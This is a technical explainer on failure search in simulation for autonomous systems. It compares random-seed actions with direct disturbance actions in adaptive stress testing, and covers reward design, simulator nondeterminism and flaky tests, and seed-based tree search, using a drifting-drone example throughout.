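# Random seeds or explicit environment distributions: choosing what the adversary controls when searching simulations for failures

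## What failure search in simulation is, and the two ways to steer it

Failure search in simulation is a method for testing autonomous systems such as aircraft collision avoidance software, self-driving vehicles and robotic ferries. An engineer connects the system's software to a simulated world, and a search algorithm creates difficult conditions in that world, run after run, until the software fails. The engineer then studies the failures to fix their causes.

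Engineers search simulations for failures when other methods are inadequate. Road and flight tests cover too few dangerous situations. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system cannot fail, is difficult to apply to large simulators with many continuous variables. Random simulation works with a simulator of any size, but a mature system fails so rarely that almost every run ends without a failure.

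The search algorithm must control some part of the simulator, and an engineer has two main options. The algorithm can pick seeds, the integers that start the simulator's random number generator, and let the simulator turn them into wind, sensor errors and traffic. Or it can set the wind, sensor errors and traffic directly. Direct control requires giving the algorithm access to more of the simulator before the first run, but it lets the algorithm adjust physical quantities a little at a time.

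### Simulators, disturbances and seeds

A simulator is a program that moves a model of the world forward in small time steps. Its state, written s, is everything the program needs to take the next step, such as the position and speed of every vehicle and the contents of the tested software's memory. The system under test is the controller, planner or vehicle software whose failures the engineer is looking for. The rest of the simulated world is the environment.

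*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the word disturbance, written x, for any random variable that can influence the environment, such as wind strength or the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles. A disturbance often consists of several numbers. For a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses six numbers per pedestrian at every time step: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

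The environment distribution, p(x | s), is a model of how likely disturbance x is when the simulator is in state s. Koren and colleagues used normal distributions centred on zero, so their average pedestrian holds course. They admit that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. Engineers build these models from expert judgement or data, which can be a lot of work.

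Programs usually get their random draws from a pseudorandom number generator, a fixed procedure that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long stream of numbers that appear random. The same seed always produces the same stream, so an engineer who sets one seed at the beginning of a run (a whole-run seed) fixes every draw that follows. The engineer can instead set a new seed at every time step (a per-step seed), in which case the sequence of seeds determines the run.

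### A drone drifting in gusts

In a simple example, a drone hovers for ten time steps. At each step a gust pushes it along a line, and the displacement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. The run counts as a failure if the total drift after the tenth gust reaches 15 metres downwind. The controller does not correct for the wind, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic exact.

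The variances of independent gusts add, so the total drift has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16 metres. Fifteen metres is 4.74 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of failure is about 1.05 in a million. An engineer who runs the simulator with unsteered random gusts, which is Monte Carlo sampling, needs about 950,000 runs on average to find one failure, or eleven days at one second per run.

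An engineer testing this drone could have three goals. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls them falsification, most-likely failure analysis and failure probability estimation. Falsification looks for any failing run, such as one with fifteen metres of wind in the first gust and calm afterwards. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing run that is most likely under the environment distribution. Failure probability estimation estimates the probability that a run fails, which is 1.05 in a million for this drone.

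### The objective of adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a family of methods for finding the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They wanted likely failures because unlikely ones are too easy to find. In a driving simulation, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid the crash.

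Their formal goal is to choose the disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on in order to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, subject to the run ending in failure.

The multiplication assumes that disturbances at different time steps are independent once the state is known.

We can find the drone's most likely failure without a search. The log-likelihood of a run, relative to a run with no wind, is minus half the sum of the squared gusts. For a fixed total of 15 metres, that sum is smallest when all the gusts are equal, so the most likely failure is ten gusts of 1.5 metres, with a relative log-likelihood of −11.25. One gust of 6 metres and nine of 1 metre produce the same total drift, but their relative log-likelihood is −22.5, so that run is about 77,000 times less likely.

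Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure is also worth finding because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of any other failure. This bound applies to each failing run individually, but not to the total probability of failure, because many slightly less likely runs also fail and their probabilities add up. The drone's 1.05 in a million is the sum over all failing runs, so an engineer can't work it out from the score of the most likely one.

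### The reward, and why it leads to the most likely failure

AST hands the search to reinforcement learning, a class of algorithms that try actions, receive a numerical reward and shift towards the actions that bring a higher total. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, while the AST objective multiplies likelihoods. Logarithms bridge the two, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The reward that Lee and colleagues use has three cases:

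- If the run ends in failure, the reward is a bonus R_E, which is zero or larger.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −d, where d is the miss distance, a number saying how close the run came to failing.
- At every earlier step, the reward is log p(x | s).

The miss distance guides the search toward failures. Without it, the scores of harmless runs would differ only by their likelihood, and the algorithm could not recognise a drift of 12 metres as an improvement on a drift of 3. Past the failure line, the bonus is the same for a drift of 15 metres as for a drift of 20, so once the search has found a failure, it works only on making that failure more likely.

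The run with the highest total reward is the most likely failure. All failing runs receive the same bonus, so only their log-likelihoods separate them. The logarithm is monotonic, meaning that a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so ranking failing runs by the sum of their log-likelihoods gives the same order as ranking them by the product of their likelihoods. Lee and colleagues credit this step of their derivation to "the convexity of the logarithm function". The logarithm is actually concave, but the result still holds because the step requires only monotonicity.

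Comparing failing runs with harmless ones takes more care, because failures usually require unusual disturbances, which give a failing run a lower log-likelihood than a quiet one. The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be larger than this difference in log-likelihood. Lee and colleagues ask for a "sufficiently large" difference between R_E and −d, and the drone example shows what can happen when it is too small. The table gives the total reward for four runs, first with a bonus of 0 and then with a bonus of 125. Log-likelihoods are measured relative to a windless run.

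| Run | Total drift | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 0 m | 0 | 15 m | −15 | −15 |
| Ten gusts of 1 m | 10 m | −5 | 5 m | −10 | −10 |
| Ten gusts of 1.5 m | 15 m | −11.25 | none | −11.25 | 113.75 |
| One gust of 6 m, nine of 1 m | 15 m | −22.5 | none | −22.5 | 102.5 |

With a bonus of zero, the run with the highest reward is a drift of 10 metres, which is not a failure, so even a perfect optimiser would return that run instead of a failure. This happens because the reward adds metres to log-probabilities, and there is no natural way to convert between them. If the engineer measured the miss distance in centimetres, the true failure would have the highest reward, still with a bonus of zero.

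Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, writes that the bonus R_E is generally 0, which is also the default in the two Julia packages described below. A bonus of zero can work well if the penalty is heavy enough. In their crosswalk search, Koren and colleagues gave no reward for a collision but subtracted 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the remaining distance when a run ended without one.

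NASA's *AdaStress*, the manual for one of those packages, gives a rule of thumb for setting the bonus. A normally distributed disturbance five standard deviations from the mean has a log-likelihood of −12.5 relative to the mean. Over 30 steps that adds up to −375, so a bonus of 375 offsets disturbances of five standard deviations at every step if the run ends in failure. The same rule gives the ten-step drone a bonus of 125, although anything above 1.25 is enough to rank a failure first. Nobody knows the minimum bonus needed before the search has run, so a generous one is sensible. With unbounded gusts, no finite bonus can rank every possible failing run above every harmless one, but the search only needs the best failure to rank first.

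The third case of the reward can also cause trouble when disturbances are continuous. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the log-likelihood of a very likely disturbance as approaching 0. That holds for probabilities, which never exceed one, but continuous disturbances have probability densities, which can. If the drone's gusts had a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the density at zero would be about 4, and each calm step would add 1.4 points to the total. If a failure ended the run early, the adversary would lose the points for all the remaining steps. Scoring each disturbance relative to the most likely one removes the problem, and AdaStress does this by default.

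### Seed actions and disturbance actions

At every time step the algorithm takes one action, in the reinforcement learning sense. With a seed action, the algorithm passes the simulator a seed. As Lee and colleagues describe the step, the simulator sets its random number generator to that seed, draws a disturbance from p(x | s) and moves to the next state. It returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. With a disturbance action, the algorithm passes the disturbance itself. For the drone, a seed action might be the integer 4127, which the simulator converts into a gust, and a disturbance action might be the value 1.5 metres.

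A search over seeds still needs an environment distribution. The reward contains log p in both cases, so a simulator that accepts seeds must still report how likely its own draws were. With seeds, the engineer avoids exposing the distributions or the drawn values to the search.

Two Julia packages offer both kinds of action under different names. In POMDPStressTesting.jl, from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), the user chooses between `ASTSeedAction` and `ASTSampleAction`. With the seed action, the user's transition function must draw and apply the random values. With the sample action, the package draws the values from distributions the user has declared and passes them to the transition function. SISL's *Guide* recommends seeds when the individual sampled values are hard to access, and samples when the user has full access to the environment and can apply each value directly.

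Moss (2021), in *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, gives similar reasons. Seeds suit a user who lacks direct access to the environment's probability distributions, or whose environment is complex. Sampling directly from the distributions "allows for finer control over the search". Moss offers this as design guidance and does not measure the benefit of the finer control. The ACAS X simulator is a real case that supports the argument from complexity. It combined sensor, aircraft and pilot models, and Lee and colleagues received the collision avoidance system as a compiled program that did not expose its internal state. To use seeds, they only needed to be able to set the simulator's global seed.

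Under `ASTSampleAction`, the gusts still come from the environment distribution, so a drone search that proposed its moves at random would meet the same mixture of gusts under either action type. But `ASTSampleAction` gives the algorithm the gust value itself instead of only a seed. A solver that can use this value may try 1.6 metres after 1.5 metres has worked well. It can't adjust seeds in the same way, because seed 4128 has no particular relation to seed 4127.

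NASA's AdaStress calls its two options `blackbox` and `graybox`. A blackbox simulation performs all its random updates internally and accepts a seed. A graybox simulation exposes its random variables and their distributions, so the algorithm can sample values and pass them back. For the drone, the engineer would declare one variable, the gust, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

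AdaStress borrowed the names `GrayBox` and `BlackBox` from POMDPStressTesting.jl but changed their meanings. In AdaStress, a simulation is either one or the other, and "black box" implies that the adversary controls seeds. In POMDPStressTesting.jl, `GrayBox` is the simulator with its environment and `BlackBox` is the system under test. A user needs both whichever action type they choose, so the name `BlackBox` does not imply seeds there. NASA warns that code written for one package will not run in the other without changes.

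### What the search may see and what it may set

Much of the confusion around "black box" comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether the algorithm can see the simulator's state during a run, and the second is whether it sets seeds or disturbance values. An engineer can answer them separately, which gives four combinations.

| | Search sets seeds | Search sets disturbance values |
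|---|---|---|
| **State hidden** | Tree search on ACAS X by Lee and colleagues | A solver choosing values from the history of its own actions |
| **State visible** | An AdaStress blackbox simulation that also returns observations | Deep reinforcement learning at the crosswalk by Koren and colleagues |

Most of the literature falls in the two cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is probably why the two questions came to be treated as one. Lee and colleagues introduce seeds when they discuss hidden state, so they hide the state and replace values with seeds in a single step. Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, go further and use "gray box" to mean fully observable and "black box" to mean partially observable.

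The other two cells are also possible. The *Tutorial* for AST Toolbox, a Python package for AST, describes a switch named `blackbox_sim_state`. When it is on, the solver does not receive the simulator's state and chooses its actions from the initial condition and its previous actions. Those actions are still disturbance values, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) presents a solver that treats the simulator as a black box in this way and works across a range of starting conditions. The remaining cell, visible state with seeds, is possible in AdaStress because a blackbox simulation can include a function that returns observations.

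A simulator's state can also be partly visible. The ship simulator of Sitorus and colleagues links separately compiled models that reveal only part of their state. The search algorithm chooses values, in this case waypoints for the other ships, and compensates for the hidden state with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier observations.

Keeping these questions apart matters when interpreting experiments. In the crosswalk scenario, Koren and colleagues compared a tree search, which builds a branching record of promising action sequences, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the actions. Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions with fewer simulator calls. But the tree search set seeds and did not use the state, while the neural network set values and received every pedestrian's relative position and velocity. Because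 the solver, its view of the state and the type of action all changed at once, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from setting values.

A hidden state does not require seeds either. Koren and colleagues point out that once the actions fix everything random in the simulator, each transition is deterministic, so the list of actions so far can stand in for the hidden state. To return to that state, the algorithm restarts the simulation and repeats the list. This works whether the actions are gusts or seeds, provided that repeating them reproduces the same run.

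## Checking that the simulator repeats a run exactly

Before choosing between seeds and disturbance values, an engineer should check whether the simulator can produce the same run twice. Seed search depends on this completely, because the integer 4127 stands for a particular gust only if the simulator turns it into that gust every time. If a stored list of seeds produces a different run when replayed, it isn't a record of the failure.

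Many simulators fail this check even between runs of the same build, when no code change could have altered what a seed means. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish intentional nondeterminism, which programmers add and can fix with a seed, from unintentional nondeterminism, which comes from bugs or from the software underneath the simulator. Setting a seed does not remove the unintentional kind.

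### Why the same seed can give a different run

The simplest reason a run fails to repeat is a random draw that bypasses the seeded generator. A simulation often consists of several programs, and the weather, the pedestrians, the other vehicles' controllers and the system under test may each draw their own random numbers. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes an elevator dispatcher from the company Orona. Its simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random changes, so the same passengers can get different elevators on different runs. Code that reads the computer's clock instead of the simulated time causes a similar problem, because the result then depends on how fast the machine is.

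Differences in thread timing are harder to see. A thread is a sequence of instructions that the operating system can run alongside others, and the system may order the threads differently from run to run. If two threads share a random number generator, the simulator may use a number for the wind that it used for a sensor in the previous run. The order also affects ordinary arithmetic, because computers round after every addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Rounding alone, which people often blame, does not make runs differ. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out that the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time, as long as it adds in the same order. Threads can change that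 order, and so can graphics processors, which split a calculation across many cores without guaranteeing which one finishes first.

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which often set the length of each physics step based on how long the previous frame took. When the computer is busy, the steps get longer and the simulator computes a slightly different path. Fixing the step length removes this cause of differences between runs.

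Large driving systems also pass messages between separate processes. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the planning module works from the latest messages it has received about the car's position, the traffic lights and the predicted movement of obstacles. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this module gives identical output for identical input. But if a position message arrives slightly late, the planner uses the previous one and may plan a different path.

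Language-model components have the same problem when they run on shared servers, even if the model always picks its most likely next token. The server groups requests that arrive together into a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size affects the order in which the graphics processor adds numbers, and the small numerical differences can eventually change a token. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the sampling. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab in which the computation is repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't control which other requests are in it.

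The effect can be large. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. Those figures compare different configurations, so results from a single server with a steady load may vary less. Using higher-precision numbers also reduces the differences, though *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that this comes with no theoretical guarantee.

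### How often simulators fail to repeat

Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, without any self-driving software in it. They ran six short scenarios 1,000 times each, with a fixed time step and hard-coded routes for cars and pedestrians. For each moment of a scenario, they calculated the standard deviation of every actor's position across the repeats. The largest standard deviation was 59 centimetres, in a scenario where a car hits a pedestrian. It reached 31 centimetres when two cars collided, and stayed below a trillionth of a metre in scenarios with only pedestrians.

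The researchers tolerated 1 centimetre of variation between repeated runs. They met that limit only by discarding everything after a collision and keeping processor load at 75% or less. Ending the run at the first collision is sensible in any case, because in one scenario a car not involved in the collision began to stray about five seconds later.

Later studies included driving software in the simulation loop and measured how often a test is "flaky", meaning its verdict changes between identical runs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving software and ran each test ten times. Osikowicz and colleagues did the same with 220 benchmark scenarios in CARLA and 1,000 generated ones in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Huai and colleagues took 658 Apollo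 scenarios that had ended in a collision and ran each nine more times.

| Study | Simulator and driving software | Tests | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |
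| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo with its own simulator | 658 | 28.4% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. For Amini and colleagues, the table gives the rate for the safety requirement with the most flaky tests, while Osikowicz and colleagues counted any change in the number of violations. Huai and colleagues started from scenarios that had already failed once, which probably favours borderline cases. Two other studies fall within the same range. The same Sheffield group had found over 31% of scenarios flaky in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), and *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%. Results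 range from 0.3% to 74%, so an engineer can't take a rate from the literature and has to measure it on their own simulator.

Comparing only verdicts also makes a simulator look more repeatable than it is. In CARLA, 124 of the 220 scenarios gave the same verdict in all ten runs, yet the detailed traces differed in all 220. In MetaDrive, the traces differed in 71 of 1,500 scenarios. The gap was even wider in Apollo, where each rerun reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, but on average only 1,116 of 231,463 planned trajectories matched the original exactly. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to see the crash again, but it isn't enough for a search that has to return to the middle of a run and continue from there.

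### Running the repeat test

The engineer should first remove the known causes of differences between runs by using a fixed physics time step, running the simulator in synchronous mode (where each component runs only in its turn), and seeding every random number generator, including those in connected programs. The test then has four parts.

1. Run one seed sequence many times and save the full trace, meaning every position, speed, sensor reading and command at every step. Compare the traces bit by bit. Some repeats should start a fresh process and others should use the simulator's reset function, since a search will reset it thousands of times.
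2. Do the same with several other seed sequences, including some that end in a collision and some that involve every type of actor.
3. Repeat under load. The most realistic load is the number of parallel simulations that the search will actually use.
4. Repeat on a second machine, preferably with a different processor. If the traces differ only between machines, the search can still work, but each failure has to carry a note of the hardware that produced it.

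The first step at which two traces differ is a good clue to the cause. If the first observation differs, the fault is in the simulator's initialisation. If the observations match and the driving command differs, the fault is in the system under test. Osikowicz and colleagues compared traces this way and found that 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios diverged within the first three observations, so one repair to the initialisation might fix most of them.

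In early trials by Chance and colleagues, Unreal's own settings for determinism made no significant difference. Giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but didn't eliminate it, and tying it to a single processor core gave an improvement of about 2%. For a language-model component, the engineer can record each reply and return it whenever the same request recurs. This makes replay exact, but it tests only one of the replies the model might have given.

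The number of repeats needed depends on how rare a deviation the engineer wants to catch. If each repeat deviates independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n repeats deviates is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 5%, 59 repeats give a 95% chance of seeing a deviation. Ten repeats, a common choice in the studies above, give only 40%. If none of the 59 repeats deviates, the engineer can be 95% confident that r is below 5%.

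Rarer deviations need far more runs: for a 95% chance of seeing one, roughly three divided by the rate at which they occur. In one of Chance and colleagues' early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, while the other three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. A hundred repeats would have had only a 26% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance would have required 998. That many runs would take 17 minutes for the drifting drone, at one second per run, but three and a half days for a driving simulator that needs five minutes per run, so most teams will have to settle for a weaker guarantee.

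### What a failed replay does to a search tree

When a tree search replays stored actions to return to an earlier point, a small chance of error at each step compounds with depth. If each step deviates 1% of the time, a ten-step replay is exact about 90% of the time, and a 50-step replay about 60% (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605).

Suppose the drone search has stored nine gusts of 1.5 metres, which bring the drift to 13.5 metres, and is about to add a tenth. During the replay, the busy simulator skips a physics update and loses a gust, leaving the drone at 12 metres. The tenth gust should bring the drift to 15 metres and cause a failure, but the drift only reaches 13.5. The algorithm records this harmless result under the branch that leads to 13.5 metres, with nothing in the tree to show the error, and becomes less likely to explore that branch again.

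A harmless branch wrongly recorded as a failure is more likely to end up in the final report than the opposite error, because the search keeps the worst run it sees. If a timing fault makes a harmless branch fail in 2% of runs, a search that visits the branch 50 times has a 64% chance of recording a failure there. Amini and colleagues measured a similar effect with the Pylot driving software. A random search that ran every test ten times and kept the worst result found 66 violations of the distance to other vehicles, while one that ran each test once found 19. The first search used ten times as much simulation per test, but in a deterministic simulator the repeated runs would have found no additional violations.

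A simple defence is to store a checksum of the simulator's state at each node and compare it with a new checksum after every replay. If the checksums differ, the algorithm discards the run and tries again. At a 60% success rate, this takes about 1.7 attempts per visit. If each step deviated 10% of the time, a 50-step prefix would need nearly 200 attempts, and the engineer would have to give up on exact replay.

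Saving and reloading the simulator's state avoids replay, but the saved state has to be complete. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight open autopilots for what they call determinacy, which means that an autopilot restarted from a position and speed in the middle of an earlier manoeuvre continues the manoeuvre as before. All eight lacked determinacy when accelerating, and seven lacked it when braking. CARLA's own autopilot crossed an intersection safely after starting at 5 metres per second. When restarted from a point on the same drive where it had been travelling at 6.3 metres per second, it accelerated less and hit the oncoming car.

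Li and colleagues separate determinacy from determinism. A program can repeat a whole run exactly and still continue differently when restarted partway through, for instance because it remembers earlier steps, so their result does not mean that these autopilots behave differently when a tester repeats a whole run. For a search tree, each snapshot must therefore include the internal memory of the system under test as well as the vehicles' positions and speeds, which is often impossible with compiled software.

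### Why setting the disturbances does not solve the problem

Disturbance actions remove one cause of variation between runs, because the search sets each disturbance directly. A gust set to 1.5 metres stays the same whatever order the threads run in. With a whole-run seed, one extra random draw by some thread would change every later gust. A per-step seed limits the change to a single step, because the next seed restarts the generator.

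The repeat test is still necessary when the search chooses disturbance actions, because everything the search does not set can still vary, including the physics, the message timing and the arithmetic on the graphics processor. Chance and colleagues hard-coded the route of every car and pedestrian, leaving no random disturbances to set, and still measured 59 centimetres of variation between runs. The Apollo reruns used the same scenario specification each time, and 187 of the 658 collisions failed to recur in at least one rerun.

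### When the variation cannot be removed

The usual response to a flaky test is to discard it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) finds few alternatives in the literature. One is to trust a result more when two different simulators agree on it. Discarding flaky tests is risky in a search for failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible behaviour in only one. The rest showed unstable control or small differences between otherwise normal drives, and some of those may be real faults. One Apollo scenario showed a serious defect in only some of its runs. In 4 of 20, the car turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a waiting vehicle, and the run ended in a collision.

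Failure under a given disturbance path x is better treated as a rate q(x), the probability that the system fails when the simulator applies x. In a deterministic simulator, q(x) is either 0 or 1. If the simulator is not deterministic, the engineer runs the path n times, counts k failures and estimates q(x) as k/n. For 4 failures in 20 runs, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to show that the path can cause a failure, but not to estimate the rate precisely. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus ten percentage points takes about 60 runs. If the search uses seeds, the simulator should also log the values it drew, so that the engineer can check whether the repeats shared the same disturbances.

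The search objective also changes, from the most likely path that fails to the path with the largest p(x) × q(x), its likelihood multiplied by its failure rate. This matters in adaptive stress testing because the most likely failure tends to sit right on the failure line, where the smallest deviation changes the verdict. Suppose timing faults add a random error to the drone's final drift, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Ten gusts of 1.5 metres, the most likely failure so far, now fail only half the time, which lowers the score from −11.25 to −11.94. Ten gusts of 1.505 metres push the drone 15.05 metres, 5 centimetres past the line. This path is only 7% less likely than the first but fails practically every time, so it scores −11.33 and the engineer can reproduce the failure on demand.

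Repeating every candidate would multiply the number of simulation runs, so it makes sense to run each path once and repeat only those that come close to failing. The miss distance is a better guide than the pass/fail verdict, since a path that fails 20% of the time passes a single run 80% of the time. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test was flaky, with F1-scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 82% to 96%. Valle and colleagues save runs when cutting a long failing test down to the part needed to reproduce the failure. Their algorithms try a shorter version first and do the full set of repeats only when necessary. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had been adding variation.

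Monte Carlo sampling doesn't need to repeat any run. Each run draws a new path and new timing variations, so the share of runs that fail estimates the simulated system's overall failure probability. Whether that estimate applies to the real system depends on where the variation comes from. An elevator dispatcher that makes random choices in simulation will also make them in the building. But physics updates skipped by an overloaded test computer have no equivalent on the road, so an engineer who can't prevent them should at least limit the load to reduce their effect.

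When debugging, an engineer can sometimes repeat one component's behavior exactly even if the whole system's behavior varies between runs. The DeFT method of Huai and colleagues records the messages between Apollo's modules, works out which ones the planner had probably received at each moment, and feeds them to the planner alone. It reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions in every rerun. The recorded messages don't change in response to the planner's actions, so the method can confirm that a new version no longer makes the same bad plan, but only a full simulation can test whether the car then drives safely.

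## Searching over random seeds

Once a simulator repeats its runs exactly, a search algorithm can steer it by choosing seeds based on the scores of earlier runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) first presented adaptive stress testing in this form. The simulator needs only some basic controls, a test for failure and a way to control the randomness. However, the algorithm cannot set a gust directly, so to get a stronger one it has to keep drawing seeds until one of them produces it.

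### What the simulator must provide

A seed search needs six things from the simulator. For the drifting drone they are:

- **Reset:** return to the same starting state every time, with zero drift and ten gusts to come.
- **Step with a seed:** restart the random number generator from that seed, draw a gust and move the drone.
- **Termination flag:** report whether the run has ended, which happens after the tenth gust.
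- **Failure flag:** report whether the drift has reached 15 metres.
- **Miss distance:** report how many metres remain to the failure line.
- **Likelihood of the draw:** report the normal density at the gust that the simulator has just drawn.

Most simulators already have the first five or can get them with little work. The likelihood is harder to get, because a library call for a random number normally returns the number without its density. Someone has to find every random draw in the code and add up the log densities, which is part of the work that using seeds was meant to avoid.

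Without the likelihood, the search can still find failures but can't rank them. Ten gusts of 1.5 metres would score no better than the far less likely run with one gust of 6 metres. The search still mostly avoids absurd failures, because fresh seeds draw gusts from the environment distribution. A single gust of 15 metres has a probability of about 4 in 10⁵¹, so no seed search will ever report one. If the simulator can log the values it drew, the engineer can score the failures afterwards, but that is too late for the scores to guide the search towards more likely failures.

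A likelihood that covers only some of the random draws can do more harm than no likelihood at all, because it looks complete. If the simulator includes the probability of the wind but not of the sensor noise, the search isn't penalized for extreme sensor errors, and the "most likely" failure it finds will tend to contain many of them.

### Whole-run seeds and per-step seeds

Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated random numbers, so finding a whole-run seed that makes the drone drift 12 metres doesn't help find one that makes it fail. Any method that looks for improvements near a good candidate, such as hill climbing or a genetic algorithm, therefore does no better on whole-run seeds than Monte Carlo sampling. For the drone, they all need about 950,000 runs per failure.

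Weak generators are an exception. In a linear congruential generator, seeds that differ by one give first outputs that differ by a constant. A search that exploited this pattern would be exploring the generator's defects instead of the drone's weather. Because only the first few draws after each reseeding matter, the pattern is also a reason to pick per-step seeds at random from the full range instead of counting 1, 2, 3.

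Per-step seeds let the search keep a good beginning and change only what follows. A simple version tries ten seeds at each step and keeps the one with the furthest drift. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54 metres, so ten steps give 15.4 metres on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. The total reaches 15 metres about 57% of the time.

The number of simulated steps depends on whether the simulator can save its state. If it can, each attempt takes 10 × 10 = 100 steps. If it can't, every try has to replay the earlier seeds, so a try at step t takes t steps, and each attempt takes 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 550 steps.

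| Search | Steps per attempt | Chance of a failure | Steps per failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run seeds | 10 | 1.05 in a million | 9.5 million |
| Best of ten seeds per step, state saved | 100 | 57% | about 175 |
| Best of ten seeds per step, replay from start | 550 | 57% | about 960 |

Even with replay, per-step seeds take about 10,000 times less computation here. But this drone suits a greedy search unusually well, because a metre of drift counts the same whenever it happens. In an aircraft encounter, a turn towards the other aircraft can set off an early alert and make the encounter safer, so the move that looks best at that step may be the wrong one.

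The greedy search also does not account for likelihood. Its failing runs overshoot the line and have uneven gusts, with an average relative log-likelihood of about −15.5. The most likely possible failure has a value of −11.25, making it roughly 70 times as likely as a run at that average. Finding failures closer to this maximum requires a search that evaluates several steps ahead and includes likelihood in its objective.

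### The tree search, step by step

Lee and colleagues call their algorithm Monte Carlo tree search for seed-action simulators, or MCTS-SA. Since the simulator hides its state, each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and the root is the empty list. One iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Reset the simulator and start at the root.
2. At a node already in the tree, add one to its visit count N. If the number of seeds tried there is below k·N^α, draw a new seed uniformly from all possible seeds.
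3. Choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, n is the number of times the search has chosen it, and c sets how much the search explores.
4. Step the simulator with that seed and move to the longer list. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is not yet in the tree, then add it.
5. Finish the run with uniformly random seeds, which is called a rollout.
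6. Add up the rewards and update the averages along the path. If the total is the highest so far, store the complete list of seeds.

The limit in step 2 is called progressive widening. There are billions of seeds, so a search that tried a new one on every visit would build a tree only one step deep. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the values used for ACAS X, a node gets its second seed on the third visit and its third on the sixth. It has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000.

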